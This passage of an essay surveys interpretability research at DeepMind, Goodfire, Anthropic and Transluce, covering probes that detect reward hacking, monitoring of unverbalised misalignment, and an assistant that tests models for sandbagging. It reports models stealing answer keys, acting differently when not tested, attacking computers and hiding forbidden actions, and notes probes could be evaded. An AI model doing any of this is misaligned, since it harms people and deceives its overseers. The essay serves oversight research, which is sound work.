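The team was more embarrassed by how long it had taken to learn this. In the first months it had mostly measured how accurately autoencoders rebuilt activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but Nanda, Engels and colleagues now point out that nobody knew how low the error had to be, or what a lower error allowed anyone to do. They still find autoencoders useful for discovering things in a model that nobody thought to look for, which a probe cannot do because someone has to choose its target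 and label the examples.

### DeepMind turns to problems it can test

On 1 December 2025, the team announced that over the previous year it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe a working method.

1. Choose a real goal that matters for making powerful AI go well, which they call a North Star.
2. Find a proxy task, an objective test on today's models. It must be one where success would actually change the researchers' minds about whether they are nearer the goal. The reconstruction error of an autoencoder fails this requirement.
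3. Try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the chain of thought. Develop something new only if these fail.

The Sonnet 4.5 case is their example of what a project should look like, and Nanda used it to open *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the next day. Anthropic needed to know how its model would behave when it did not suspect it was being tested. Subtracting one direction partly answered that question, and researchers did not have to find the circuit that recognises tests to do it.

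The method lets researchers follow their curiosity for a limited time, then use a proxy task to check whether what they discovered is real. The team says this is no longer mechanistic interpretability, but considers the question unimportant. Its researchers have skills and tools that other safety work needs, and it would rather use them there than limit itself to work that resembles traditional interpretability.

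The team considers near-complete reverse-engineering far out of reach, but it cannot rule out that more time and investment would make it possible, and it does not ask others to stop trying. This position is more hesitant than some accounts of the change imply. Nanda has sometimes been blunter. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious vision was probably dead.

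### Probes for reward hacking

Goodfire's work on reward hacking is a fair example of what a pragmatic approach can produce. A model hacks its reward when it scores well without doing what its developers wanted, for instance by stealing an answer key. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports this in 50 to 96% of attempts by three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, across three common tests for agents. The rates are so high partly because Goodfire defines hacking broadly. Reasoning about hidden tests can count, and so can copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently.

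To find a signal for hacking, the researchers used simple artificial examples of code and calculated

*w* = (average *h* on examples with hacking) − (average *h* on examples without)

They then looked for the internet text that lay farthest along *w*. One passage described computer makers who design machines to be fast only during speed tests. Another described an image-translation program that cheated by hiding information in its pictures. Neither resembles the artificial examples, so the direction seems to represent a fairly general idea of gaming a measure. Probes for this signal detected cases that language models reading the chain of thought had missed. The probes also worked on tasks well outside those they were trained on.

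The title claims more than this. The two passages are about *other* agents cheating, so a model might activate the same direction when it reads about a cheat, or when it considers cheating and decides against it. "Know" may be the right word in many of the cases, but a difference of averages cannot establish that, or show how the model came to cheat.

For monitoring, that may not matter much. A probe needs a few thousand multiplications per token, while a second language model reading the same transcript needs billions. Goodfire mentions that Anthropic's investigation of its recent security incidents covered 481 million transcripts. At that scale, a monitor needs to be both fast and accurate, because if it wrongly flagged one transcript in 1,000, people would have to review 481,000. Goodfire hopes developers will use the probes to pause suspicious runs and to fix tasks that encourage cheating.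 Neither use adds the probe's score to the training loss, which could teach the model to evade the probe.

The method's weakness is that researchers have to know what to look for. They could write examples of reward hacking because people have long cheated on tests. If a model caused harm through a concept that people lack, nobody could write the examples the method needs to average.

### Anthropic follows a year later

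On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, it has moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Lindsey attributes the change mainly to the growing demand for quick answers.

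Part of that demand comes from the decline of other methods. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported a related decline in what Astra's reasoning reveals. When models write down less, monitors have to rely more on their activations. Demand also comes from incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

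It now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that models do not put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise. Turning activations into text has gone better than full explanation. Anthropic had complained that earlier tools, such as attribution graphs, produced complex output that only trained researchers could interpret. The company now runs monitors in production that are based on text-writing tools. Lindsey cautions that these are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

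With 2027 four weeks away, that admission is hard to reconcile with Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems by then. It fits Nanda's forecast of a useful but imperfect layer much better. Yet the update undermines part of the reasoning behind that forecast, since Nanda had considered chain-of-thought monitoring the easier option. As chain-of-thought monitoring gets worse, reading activations becomes more valuable, even if the tools for it don't improve.

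A reader of Nanda's essay had raised a further difficulty with investigations. Finding out that a model is deceptive is a separate job from convincing other people of it, and the reader doubted that evidence from activations would persuade anyone. Lindsey wants public explanations of misbehaviour that outsiders can follow. If a company has to explain an attack on somebody else's computers, "a direction in layer 40 was active" is not an adequate explanation, and a sentence written by a tool that sometimes makes things up is not much better.

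Both laboratories have given up, at least for now, the idea that a complete explanation should come before applications. Neither has concluded that transparency is unnecessary. Both still read and alter activations, and Anthropic now depends on doing so more than before.

### In defence of the ambitious aim

Some researchers consider even this a mistake. One, commenting on DeepMind's announcement, objected to asking in advance how a line of research will pay off. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how understanding mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had their theories, and that they might have done something smaller if they had followed only plans they expected to work within ten years. The commenter thought much of AI safety was settling for small improvements, and feared that newcomers would give up on understanding intelligence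 without ever learning that anyone had tried.

Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, so anyone who thinks they can reduce the danger should lean towards such improvements. A third pointed out that open-ended curiosity also drove the development of AI and so helped create the danger.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 post, objects more sharply. It argues that interpretability takes a lot of resources, and that under DeepMind's rules it has to compete on practical results with methods that need fewer. The work that survives will be whatever beat the simple baseline, whether or not it taught anyone how the model works. The post thinks autoencoders that write explanations, its example, fail on both counts. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and the sentence may be invented. It argues that researchers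 should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

The warning about selection seems right. The circuit that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition wouldn't win on any proxy task, since a calculator adds better, but researchers learned from it that a model's account of its own arithmetic can be wrong. Still, the sparse autoencoder episode is a problem for the purists, because the team was pursuing understanding, with its own metric, and couldn't tell for months whether it was gaining any.

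Much of this disagreement is about where the next unit of effort should go, which depends on how much one more team would raise the chance of fully explaining advanced models in time. Nobody can measure that. Suppose a full explanation would halve the risk of a catastrophe, and one more team would raise the chance of having it in time by a tenth of a percentage point. The team's work would then cut the expected risk by 0.05%, and a better monitor that reliably cuts the risk by 1% would do twenty times as much. But if the team would raise the chance by five points, its work would cut the expected risk by 2.5% and be the better choice, even though full explanation is equally important in both cases. DeepMind's experience suggests that the smaller number is nearer the truth for the methods of 2024. If Cammarata is right that neurons are mostly readable after all, the larger one may be more plausible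 than it seemed when DeepMind's team changed course.

There is also a reason for some researchers to keep pursuing full explanation while most do not. A proxy task needs an answer that researchers can already check, so it directs effort towards concepts they already have. Exploratory work does not have this restriction. A laboratory that kept only work that beat the baselines would have few ways left to discover a concept that nobody was looking for.

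### A model that answers questions about other models

Transluce wants another model to do much of the work. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes an assistant that people could ask, for example, whether a model is hiding an objective or treats users differently once it has guessed who they are. The assistant would turn the question into a test, produce data that satisfies it, and let a person run the code to check.

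The plan treats the model under study as a small world. A program can act on this world by changing a prompt, fine-tuning the weights or altering activations, and measure it by reading outputs or activations. Steinhardt gives the example of sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose.

1. The program takes a description of a kind of task, such as coding problems of moderate difficulty, and has a language model write 20 tasks that fit it.
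2. It gives the model under study each task twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without.
3. A judge, also a language model, scores the skill of each reply from 0 to 10.
4. The program reports whether the average score was more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

To find cases of sandbagging, the assistant has to work backwards, from "the gap is more than 1.5" to descriptions of tasks that would produce it. Training would give it the programs and some of their outputs, *o*_known, and reward it for predicting the rest. In outline, it maximises the average of

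log P(*o*_hidden | program, *o*_known)

Steinhardt points out that such data can never be wrong, because the outputs come from running the program. Transluce plans to generate programs from the experiments in existing research papers and train on a large collection of them. It would then add harder tasks with checkable answers, and only after that teach the assistant to converse. It would build the system in stages, modelled on the progression from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and check at each stage whether the approach is working.

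This is an attractive way around the vault problem. The reporter there learned from human judgements, which a clever thief could corrupt, while the assistant would learn from what happened in an experiment. But this protects only the result, not its interpretation. A gap of 1.5 points might arise because the label distracts the model, and a model that hides its ability only when it is fully convinced it is being tested might ignore such a crude label. Steinhardt's working hypothesis is that a program can express any well-defined oversight question. The commenter who complained in 2021 that nobody can define what it means to understand a model would say that this leaves out the difficult questions.

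The assistant would also be a large network that nobody understands. People would trust it for the same reason they would trust a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because they could run the check themselves, so it would not need to be readable. This could work even for a concept without a name. Suppose a model sandbagged on a class of tasks that had nothing in common that a person could see. The assistant might describe the class badly, but it could still list tasks in it, and anyone could run those tasks and measure the gap in performance. They would then know when the model was sandbagging, even if they didn't know what triggered it.
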